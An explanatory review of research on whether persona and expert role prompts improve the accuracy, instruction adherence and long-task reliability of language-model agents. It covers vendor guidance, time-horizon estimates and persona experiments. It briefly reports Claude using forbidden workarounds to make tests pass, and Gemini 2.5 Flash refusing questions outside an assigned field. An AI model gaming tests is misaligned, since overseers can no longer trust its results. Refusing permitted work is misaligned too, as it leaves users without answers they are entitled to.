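# Do Persona and Role Prompts Make AI Agents More Reliable on Long Tasks?

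## What is a role prompt, and what counts as reliability on a long task?

A role prompt is text that tells a language model who it is, such as "You are a tax lawyer". Many developers put one, such as "You are a senior software engineer", at the top of an AI agent's prompt. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. The role prompt is usually part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation or run. People tend to call it a persona prompt when it describes a character or personality. A role prompt that claims skill in the task's field is an expert persona.

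The simplest version is a bare role line:

> You are a senior software engineer.

A developer can add a personality to it:

> You are Mara, a senior software engineer. You are patient and curious, you distrust clever code, and you like to leave a project tidier than you found it.

Or the developer can run the role and the task instructions together:

> You are a senior software engineer. Fix the failing tests in this repository. Read each file before you edit it, run the whole test suite after every change, and do not alter the tests themselves.

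This last prompt combines a role with an order to run the test suite after every change. If an agent fixes more bugs with it than with a prompt that only asks for the tests to pass, you can't tell from the comparison whether the role or the order made the difference. Isolating the role requires comparing the full prompt with a version that drops only the first sentence and keeps every instruction. Mara's prompt has a milder version of this problem. "You distrust clever code" describes a character, but it also works as a coding instruction, and the whole prompt is more than four times as long as the bare line.

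A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the thing being tested, that could explain the result, such as an instruction to run the test suite. A mediator is something the role changes that in turn affects the result, such as the length of the answer. A placebo prompt is neutral text of the same length as the role text, which lets an experimenter separate the effect of the role from the effect of added words. The no-persona baseline, the usual point of comparison, is the same model and task without the role text.

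### Why people use roles, and what the model makers advise

Role lines take almost no effort to write. A language model learned from text by all sorts of people, so naming an expert might draw out the kind of text that experts write. Companies also use role lines to give a customer-service bot a name, a tone and a subject to keep to.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to recommend roles on both grounds. In the guide it had online in November 2025, it called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and listed "enhanced accuracy" as the first benefit, citing legal analysis and financial modeling as examples. That claim is hard to reconcile with the null results from experiments on expert personas. Anthropic also told developers to reserve the system prompt for the role and put task instructions in the user's message, but its own samples did not always separate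 the two. In a sample for a corporate chatbot called AcmeBot, the role line was immediately followed by a list of duties, such as analyzing technical documents, and a request for a "professional, concise tone".

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, no longer promises that roles improve accuracy. Its advice on roles has shrunk to a code sample and two sentences, which say that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that "even a single sentence makes a difference". Anthropic still says that other techniques improve accuracy, such as including a few well-chosen examples in the prompt. It also recommends asking most of its models to check their work against stated criteria, especially in code and mathematics. Its advice on long tasks covers tests, progress notes and version control, but not roles. The company gives no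 reason for the change, so the shorter passage may reflect new measurements or just a shorter guide.

OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, suggests opening the developer message (its equivalent of the system prompt) with a section called "Identity", which covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and high-level goals. Instructions, examples and background material follow. This advice appears in its general guide to prompt engineering, which uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples. OpenAI comes closest to making a claim about results in its advice on coding, where it calls prompting "most effective" when developers define the agent's role, show it how to use its tools, require thorough testing and set formatting standards. The claim is about these four practices together, not the role alone. One of OpenAI's sample prompts also combines a role with other instructions. It opens by calling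 the model "a world class web developer", then gives a four-step procedure that begins with writing a grading rubric.

OpenAI's emphasis on roles has shifted from model to model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, role definitions had come to look outdated but returned to the top of the recommended structure with GPT-5.5, along with advice to start from the smallest prompt that does the job. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends putting roles in the system message, with guidance on tone. None of the sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* assigns a role. They describe behavior instead, such as when to carry on without asking, how much to test, and when to hand work to another agent. I don't read that as advice against roles, since OpenAI wrote the samples to adjust particular tendencies of GPT-6 Astra.

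### Agents, trajectories and three outcomes

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record so far, then produces an action, such as a command to run or an edit to a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. The full record of one run is called the trajectory. A short trajectory may have five steps, and a long coding run may have several hundred.

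Experiments on role prompts measure different outcomes. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Instruction adherence is the share of explicit instructions, such as a word limit or required format, that the output satisfies. Task completion is the share of whole tasks that an agent finishes correctly.

Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. A legal answer can be correct but run to 400 words when the prompt allowed 200, and a role that makes answers neater could improve adherence without correcting any factual errors. A model can also follow each instruction most of the time but often miss at least one. If it obeys each of ten instructions 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent, only about 60% of its outputs obey all ten.

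For agents, following instructions and completing the task can even conflict. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at following long instructions but also more sensitive to its context, so an unclear or conflicting line in an instruction file may cause it to pause and leave work unfinished. Agents can also break instructions in order to finish. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes relies on workarounds to make tests pass, and a benchmark that only runs the tests would count such a task as complete, even if the instructions had ruled out the workaround.

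### Reliability over many steps and many runs

Reliability is how consistently an agent completes a task and obeys its instructions across repeated runs of the same task. Reliability falls as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing an *n*-step task is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
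|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If a role raised an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5%, the share of 100-step tasks it finished would thus rise from about a third to three in five. An experimenter who scored single answers would need roughly 4,700 with the role and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With 100-step tasks, about 65 runs of each kind would be enough. A null result on single answers therefore doesn't rule out an effect on long tasks, whether helpful or harmful.

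An agent may also fail on some repeats of a task it can complete. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent tries at the same task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the *k* tries succeeds, and for the same agent pass@5 is above 99.9%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best one, but a company whose agent issues refunds to customers needs pass^k, because every customer gets only one attempt.

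To estimate pass^k for one task, an experimenter runs the task more than *k* times and calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate for *k* = 5 is 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average because the power magnifies overestimates of the success rate more than underestimates.

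Two agents can both score 80% on a benchmark that runs each task once and still differ greatly in reliability. An agent that always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two has a pass^5 of 80%, while one with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^5 of 33%.

Real runs violate the table's assumptions that steps are independent and that errors are never repaired. An agent that misreads the goal at step 3 will probably go wrong at many later steps. When errors cluster in a few runs like this, more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts. Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent repaired half its errors before they did any damage, a success rate of 99.5% per step would be equivalent to 99.75%, and completion over 100 steps would rise from 61% to 78%.

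Much of the vendors' advice on long runs is about recovering from errors. Anthropic recommends writing tests before the work starts and using version control, so that the agent can restore earlier checkpoints. OpenAI tells developers to have the model validate its edits carefully, since the editing tool may return "Done" even when an edit has failed. A role prompt might conceivably affect recovery too, by changing how often the agent checks its work but not how often it makes errors, and a test of single answers would not detect that effect.

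### How long a task current agents can do

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the model's probability of success, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for ten hours.

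Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the figure was up to 27 hours in November 2026 for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

An agent is far from reliable on tasks at its 50% horizon. With an even chance of success, it would complete such a task in all of five independent attempts only 3% of the time. METR also calculates horizons at 80% success, which are shorter and less certain. In a March 2026 note on its earlier set of about 230 tasks, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The confidence intervals often spanned a factor of two in both directions,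 partly because the set had too few tasks for such a wide range of lengths.

The human times are uncertain too. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon estimate.

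Work outside benchmarks may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with horizons based on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and put the METR-style horizons at 33 and 41 times the companies' own. The METR-style figures are extrapolated from a general index of model capability, so the comparison is weaker evidence against METR's direct measurements than against forecasts built on them. It still gives a reason to treat 27 hours as a figure for well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and to expect shorter horizons on messy ones.

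When judging experiments on role prompts, how difficulty changes with task length matters as much as how long the longest tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. The step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most experiments on role prompts use tasks at the short end of this scale, and many consist of a single question and answer.

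## Does telling a model it is an expert make its answers more accurate?

Most experiments on expert personas use single questions with known answers. The experimenter puts a line such as "You are an expert in physics" before each physics question and compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy without the line. In 2023 several groups reported gains from roles, in one case of 60 points. Larger experiments since then have found that an expert persona usually changes accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowers it. It helps in some cases, but nobody has found a good way to predict which.

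### The first positive results

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5 on 12 sets of short reasoning problems and used the bare question as the baseline. Their prompt put a two-message exchange before each question, rather than just a role line. In the first message for arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent math teacher who always teaches problems correctly, and that the user was one of its students. The second message was a reply enthusiastically accepting the role, which the researchers had picked from several that the model wrote.

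Accuracy rose on 10 of the 12 sets and fell by 0.2 or 0.3 points on the other two, where the baseline was already above 97%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. On Last Letter, where the model has to join the last letters of several names, it rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. The paper opens with these two gains, but the median gain over the 12 sets was only 2.6 points.

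The role prompt produced its three largest gains on tasks where GPT-3.5 did not reason step by step by default: Last Letter, following a series of coin flips, and tracking objects as people swap them. Adding "Let's think step by step" without a role also produced large gains on these tasks. Accuracy was higher with this instruction than with the role on coin flips (98.8% against 89.4%) and swapped objects (73.5% against 67.7%), but lower on Last Letter. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role improves accuracy by implicitly triggering step-by-step reasoning. On the nine datasets where the model already reasoned this way by default, the average gain from the role was about 3 points.

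This mechanism can help newer models less, because many of them reason step by step by default. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested the step-by-step instruction on six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, with 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand. The average improvement was zero.

Kong's role texts also included task instructions. The Last Letter prompt described a teacher showing students how to form a new word by joining last letters, and the model's reply described the task again. To check whether length alone explained the gains, the researchers replaced that reply with generic offers of help. Accuracy was 60.8% with no reply, between 69.4% and 75.6% with the generic replies, and 84.2% with the original. The generic replies produced between a third and two thirds of the original's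 gain. The original did better than longer generic replies, so length can't fully explain the gain, but it was also the only reply that restated the task.

Kong and colleagues also varied the role itself on two sets of arithmetic problems, AQuA and SVAMP.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
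| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The police officer role did as well as the mathematician role on SVAMP and nearly as well on AQuA, so most of the gain came from something other than claimed skill in mathematics, perhaps the two-message format. The bare role line, "you are a math teacher" with a request to answer the question, scored 57.1% on AQuA, 3.6 points above the baseline. That difference is nine of the set's 254 questions, small enough to be due to chance.

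*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), another influential paper, measured which answers GPT-4 preferred, not which were more accurate. GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph-long expert identity to suit each of 52,000 instructions, then answered as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with plain answers from the same model, and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain one 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated judges can reward length for its own sake. The identities could also contain part of the answer. The one for "Describe the structure of an atom" already mentioned protons, neutrons, electrons, the central nucleus and the shells around it.

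When Vaugrante and colleagues tried the technique on their 750 questions and scored the answers as right or wrong, accuracy rose by about 1 point across the six models (p = .21). That result is roughly consistent with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of two and a half. It is also compatible with the finding about GPT-4's preferences, since answers can be fuller and more pleasing without being correct more often.

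The third early result comes from *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), which tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions in the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. The model scored highest when the persona was an expert in the question's subject, lower when it was an expert in a neighboring subject, and lower still when it was an expert in an unrelated field. The study also tested four "neutral" personas, such as a student and an average person, but no prompt without a persona. The ranking therefore shows that the choice of role mattered to this model, but not whether the right expert raised accuracy or the wrong one lowered it. Kong's careless student showed that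 a role can lower accuracy.

### 162 roles and a reversed conclusion

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) ran a much broader test in the first version of their paper, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*. They collected 162 roles, including 112 occupations; most of the rest were relationships such as friend, mother or boss. They tested these roles on 2,457 MMLU questions with three small open models (FLAN-T5-XXL, LLaMA-2-7b-chat and OPT-iml-max-1.3B), using the question alone as the control. They reported that specifying a role improved performance by at least 20% over the control, and that interpersonal roles helped consistently.

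Schulhoff (2024), in *Is Role Prompting Effective?*, doubted that the differences between the roles were statistically significant. He had tested 12 role prompts of his own on GPT-4-turbo, using about 2,000 MMLU questions. One prompt described a "genius level Ivy league Professor" who never makes mistakes, and another described an idiot who can't solve problems. The idiot prompt scored 2.2 points higher than the genius prompt, which scored lowest of all the prompts. A gap of that size on 2,000 questions could be partly due to chance, but the result would be unlikely if claiming expertise greatly improved accuracy.

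The final version of the Zheng study, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), reversed the earlier conclusion. It tested the same 162 roles on 2,410 questions, using nine models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Most roles showed no significant difference from the control, and some lowered accuracy. Zheng and colleagues changed the models, prompt templates and questions between versions, so the results don't show which change removed the earlier gain. The later version deserves more weight because it covers more models and newer ones.

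Matching the role to the subject helped slightly. In a regression across the models, a role from the question's own field raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with a role from another field. At that rate, a lawyer persona would answer about four more legal questions correctly in every thousand than a doctor persona would. Even an effect this small was statistically significant because there were so many questions and roles.

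Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a program could choose a good role for each question. They tried the role whose wording most resembled the question, the best role for the question's field, and a classifier trained to predict which roles would lead to the right answer. Most of these methods did only marginally better than a random role, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Accuracy rose significantly when the researchers instead picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers.

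That last figure makes roles look more promising than they are. It counts a question as solved if any of 162 prompts leads to the right option, so it resembles pass@k, with roles in place of repeated runs. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. The 162 roles were far from independent, since on most models they tended to get the same questions right, but even modest random variation would produce a large apparent benefit from picking the best role for each question in hindsight. No selection method can recover this benefit, because nothing about the question predicts which role will produce the right answer by chance. A fair comparison would run the no-role prompt 162 times with some randomness and keep the best answer to each question.

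Free-form answers show much the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the answers. Accuracy averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale both with no role and with a generic expert role. Two methods that picked the most fitting of 38 detailed expert roles for each question scored slightly lower, at 3.99 and 4.01. The roles made the answers deeper but less clear.

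### Repeated runs on harder questions

By 2025, MMLU was no longer difficult for good models, and most earlier experiments had asked each question once per prompt. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil and colleagues (2025) instead tested six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

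There were three kinds of roles: experts in the question's field, experts in another field, and people with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler. Assigning an expert in the question's field did not significantly improve accuracy over using no persona, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the main exception. Experts in another field usually made little difference but sometimes reduced accuracy. Low-knowledge roles generally reduced it.

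Some of the harm from mismatched roles came from refusals and had little to do with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer questions outside its assigned field, and a refusal earns no credit on a multiple-choice test even if the model could have answered correctly. Developers can notice a refusal more easily than a wrong answer, and they might fix it by adding a line that permits the model to work outside its specialty.

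Running each question 25 times gives a much steadier estimate than running it once. On GPQA Diamond, this produces 4,950 answers per prompt, so random variation between runs hardly matters. But those answers cover only 198 questions, and if a role happened to suit a few of them, repeating the runs would not remove that effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about these models on these questions, but somewhat weaker evidence about graduate-level questions in general.

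Matched expert personas can also reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that even their shortest expert persona lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%.

### Three criteria for a well-behaved role

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) began *Principled Personas* by asking what a role should do. They reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI models, and that several, including the one by Salewski and colleagues, lacked a no-persona control. Their experiment tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 multiple-choice and free-answer questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics, but each question still required only a single response.

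Write *M*(*p*, *T*) for a model's accuracy on task *T* with persona *p*, and *M*(∅, *T*) for its accuracy with no persona. The first criterion, expertise advantage, is the difference between the two:

> Adv(*p*, *T*) = *M*(*p*, *T*) − *M*(∅, *T*)

Luz de Araujo and colleagues hold that telling a model it is an expert in the task's field should not make its answers less accurate. They don't require an improvement, since a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert.

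Robustness concerns details that have no bearing on the task, such as a name or a favorite color. For a set *I* of such irrelevant personas, it is the result of the worst one:

> Rob(*I*, *T*) = min Adv(*p*, *T*), over all *p* in *I*

Ideally it is zero, because "Your name is Gustavo" should make no difference to an algebra problem.

Fidelity asks whether accuracy follows the order that the personas imply, so that a graduate does better than someone with a primary school education:

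> Fid(*P*) = τ(expected order, observed order)

Here *P* is a set of personas that differ in education level, closeness to the field, or degree of specialization. τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, six education levels form 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the expected order and three are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. It ranges from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair is in the expected order.

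Expert personas met the first criterion in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. With an expert identity written for each question, it never did significantly worse than its baseline, and with moderately specialized experts it did significantly better on 37% of tasks. Very specialized experts lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-27B on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved. Expert roles helped or did no harm in history for every model, but they did harm or failed to help in physics and engineering.

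In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy often rose with the persona's level of education, with a significant positive correlation in 51% to 88% of tasks. The Qwen models mostly did not show this fidelity to the persona. High fidelity doesn't help someone who only wants correct answers, because a model can achieve it by doing badly as an uneducated person. Across all models, accuracy rose by 0.7 points with each additional level of education, 0.2 points with each step closer to the task's field, and 0.8 points with each step of specialization.

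### The worst of twelve names

In *Principled Personas*, adding irrelevant details to a persona, such as a name or color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The share of tasks in which the worst name or color made a significant difference ranged from 14% (colors for Qwen2.5-3B) to 59% (colors for Llama-3.1-70B and names for Llama-3.1-8B).

These figures are inflated because Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried 12 names and six colors on each task and kept only the worst result from each group. The lowest of 12 noisy scores will usually be below the baseline even if no name has any real effect. Suppose each name changes 50 answers in a 500-question task, and each change is equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One name's score would then typically be about 1.4 points above or below the baseline, while the worst of 12 would on average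 be 2.3 points below it.

Significance tests have the same problem. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level still shows a significant drop 2.5% of the time. The probability of at least one false drop is 26% across 12 independent tests and 14% across six. Unless the test accounts for this selection, the result for Qwen2.5-3B with colors is about what chance alone would produce.

Chance can't account for everything, though. The rate of 59% is far above either figure, and no plausible amount of noise produces a drop of nearly 30 points on tasks with hundreds of questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression to the effects of all the irrelevant personas, not just the worst, and found a significant loss on average. The cause is less certain, because their software extracted answers by matching text patterns, so a persona that led the model to format its answers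 unexpectedly could lower the score without affecting the reasoning. The researchers tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, which made the 70-billion-parameter class more robust but didn't help the smaller models.

For someone who writes system prompts, the average loss from irrelevant details matters more than the worst case, because a developer who names an agent Mara is using one arbitrary name, not the worst of 12. The worst case is still a reason to test the exact prompt before using it, since a detail that looks harmless may reduce accuracy.

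### How "no average benefit" fits with "mostly neutral or positive"

Zheng and colleagues found no general benefit from roles, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found expert roles neutral or better in most tasks. These findings are compatible because Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted "no significant difference" as a success. By that standard, a role with no effect would succeed in about 97.5% of tasks, failing only when chance produced what looked like a significant drop. A success rate of 78% is therefore worse than that of a role with no effect, and only the models near 100% match or exceed it.

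Gains and losses can also cancel out. For example, an expert role might raise accuracy by 3 points on four tasks, lower it by 4 points on three, and leave the other 20 unchanged. It would be neutral or better on 24 of 27 tasks, or 89%, but its average effect would be zero. A developer couldn't predict from either figure whether the role would help on a particular task.

The experiments also differed in the roles they tested. Zheng and colleagues used the same 162 roles for every question, so most pairings of role and question made little sense. In *Principled Personas*, only experts that another model had tailored to each question produced a significant average gain. Fixed experts, such as "You are an expert in biology" for every biology question, had a positive but nonsignificant effect. A line such as "You are a senior software engineer" is also a fixed role. A tailored identity may help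 by naming the relevant topic, such as elastic collisions in a physics problem, in which case the gain would come from the hint rather than the claim of expertise.

Results also depend on small differences in format. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, using five small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tried every combination of four ways of phrasing the persona, four ways of phrasing the question and three levels of randomness in the output. The best and worst personas changed from one combination to another, so two careful experimenters could test the same roles on the same model and recommend different ones. The phrasing of the question caused more instability than the randomness setting did.

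With a given persona, the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate of the five models, differed by only 1.6 points on average between two combinations. But of the questions it answered correctly in at least one of the 48 combinations, it answered only 47% correctly in all of them. Like the worst of 12 names, this second measure is strict because it takes only one bad result to lower it. A model with a 98% chance of being right each time would answer correctly in all 48 independent tries only 38% of the time. Still, a stable overall score can hide considerable change in which questions the model gets right, which matters to anyone who needs the same answer every time.

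Negative roles seem to affect accuracy more consistently than positive ones. Telling a model that it was a careless student, a math rookie or a toddler mostly lowered its accuracy, in experiments two years apart and on different models, although Schulhoff's "idiot" role is a counterexample. This difference makes sense if a model already answers as well as it can by default, because a role can then make its answers worse, but calling it an expert gives it no new knowledge.

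### What multiple-choice tests can't show about agents

These experiments rule out large, general gains on the models they tested, but they are not sensitive enough to rule out small ones. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 70.5% with 80% probability would take about 130,000 questions with the role and another 130,000 without it. If both conditions used the same questions and the role changed the correctness of only one answer in ten, about 31,000 questions would be enough. No experiment described here had that many distinct questions. An effect that small could still add up over an agent's many steps.

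However, multiple-choice scores don't reliably predict an agent's results. A multiple-choice question gives the model everything it needs, including a short list of answers that contains the correct one. An agent has to decide what to look at, when to run a test, whether to believe the result and when to stop, and multiple-choice scores don't measure these decisions. An agent can also often look up a fact it doesn't remember, so a role that slightly impaired its recall might do no damage.

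Real tasks also cross fields. Fixing a billing system may require reading a tax rule, querying a database and writing to a customer. A benchmark can match an expert to each question, but a role line in a system prompt stays the same throughout the run, so it will fit some steps poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals suggest one way this could go wrong, though none of these experiments tested it on an agent.

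The evidence is also limited by the models tested. None is newer than 2025, and most are open models small enough to run cheaply thousands of times. The evidence covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 far better than it covers the models developers now use for work lasting hours.

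## Do roles help or hurt when the work is open-ended and the instructions are strict?

Agents mostly produce open-ended work, such as reports, plans and code, and developers often set rules for its length, format and wording. Multiple-choice tests can't measure how good such work is or whether it follows the rules. Two experiments from 2026 tested roles on open-ended requests, and in both, a role made answers read more like an expert's. In one of them, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), strict adherence to explicit instructions also fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models tested. The evidence that adherence fell is strong, but there are reasons to think the usual drop is smaller. Neither experiment gave the models tools, and the longest conversations had five exchanges.

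### Pairs of prompts that differ by one phrase

Ji and colleagues searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for users who had given the model a role, such as cardiologist or analyst, and then asked for a substantial piece of work. From each conversation they made two prompts for the same task, one with the role and one without. They dropped tasks that depended on the role and pairs whose role-free version still contained traces of the role.

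They then added the same one to three constraints to both prompts. The constraints followed IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden word, JSON output or a fixed closing phrase. An answer passed only if it obeyed all its constraints, which is stricter than measuring the share of instructions obeyed.

Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, played the user and extended each conversation to three to five exchanges. The final set had about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each model tested, with answers averaging 600 to 1,700 words. Only the first exchange isolates the effect of the role, because after that the simulated user was replying to different answers in the two conversations. The simulator's instructions also named the role, apparently in both versions, so the simulated user may have hinted at the role even in conversations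 meant to have none.

The adherence figures seem to come from first answers alone, so they describe single long answers rather than behavior over a conversation. The eight models produced about 21,450 conversations with an average of 1.54 constraints each. That makes roughly 33,000 constraints, which matches the number of observations in Ji and colleagues' analysis of adherence.

Qwen3.5-397B also judged the quality of the answers. The researchers had a model write three to seven yes-or-no questions for each aspect of quality, based on the role-free request, and the judge applied the same questions to both answers. They converted the share of questions each answer passed into a score from 1 to 5. One aspect, expert depth, is whether an answer goes beyond generic explanation by setting priorities, weighing trade-offs and covering unusual cases. Another, procedural fidelity, is whether a plan,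 table or program is complete enough to use.

### Deeper answers, more broken constraints

| Model | Expert depth, no role | Expert depth, role | Adherence, no role | Adherence, role | Change in adherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 | 3.55 | 76.9% | 52.4% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 3.76 | 80.3% | 53.4% | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | 3.91 | 80.3% | 53.2% | −27.1 |
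| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30.1 |

Ji and colleagues report that depth rose by about 19 percentage points for the Qwen models and 7.7 for GPT-5.4. They divided the change in score by five, but the scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of only four points. The share of checklist questions passed therefore rose by more, about 24 percentage points for the largest Qwen model and 10 for GPT-5.4. Procedural fidelity rose in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it fell by 0.24 on the five-point scale.

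Ji and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off, but two of the models gained almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fewer instructions and wrote less complete answers, with no gain in depth. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest loss in adherence and a depth gain of only 0.05. The researchers attribute the trade-off to an expert's explanatory style competing with the constraints. Llama's result fits this explanation poorly, since it broke many more constraints without sounding noticeably more expert.

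There are too many pairs for chance to explain the losses, but the role sometimes helped. The paper's effect sizes imply that for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 26% of pairs passed only without the role and 9% passed only with it. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 2%.

### Sepsis, with and without a data scientist

One user asked for a framework, with Python examples, to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Both versions of the prompt required exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase, but only one included the words "as a data scientist".

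Without those words, the model described a generic pipeline that used a random forest, a standard prediction method, to forecast each patient's risk and then simulated treatments such as early antibiotics. With them, it added SMOTE, which generates synthetic examples of a rare group, because few patients in the data had sepsis. It also added SHAP to show clinicians why the system flagged a particular patient. Its answer also included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, which is standard for sepsis, can cause brain swelling after a head injury, and suggested considering drugs that raise blood pressure first.

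The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2, meaning that the first answer passed none of the checklist questions and the second passed 80%. The second answer is more useful to someone building such a system. But Ji and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration. Some of the second answer's best material is also medical, which a "data scientist" role would not obviously prompt, and another run without the role might have produced some of it too.

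A high depth score also doesn't mean the advice is right. For spinal injuries, the answer recommended aggressive fluids and noted that neurogenic shock "often mimics sepsis", but that resemblance seems more like a reason to check the diagnosis first. Ji and colleagues don't say whether either answer kept to eight sentences.

### Which constraints broke

The role reduced compliance most for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required and forbidden words, length limits, and fixed closing phrases. Compliance with constraints on the outer format, such as a title or section labels, was less affected. Ji and colleagues describe this difference but don't give rates for each type of constraint.

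In one example, the user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the expression and passed. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a usage note, which together contained four commas. In the note, the model wrote that the expression had no commas, as instructed, but it had not applied the rule to its own prose.

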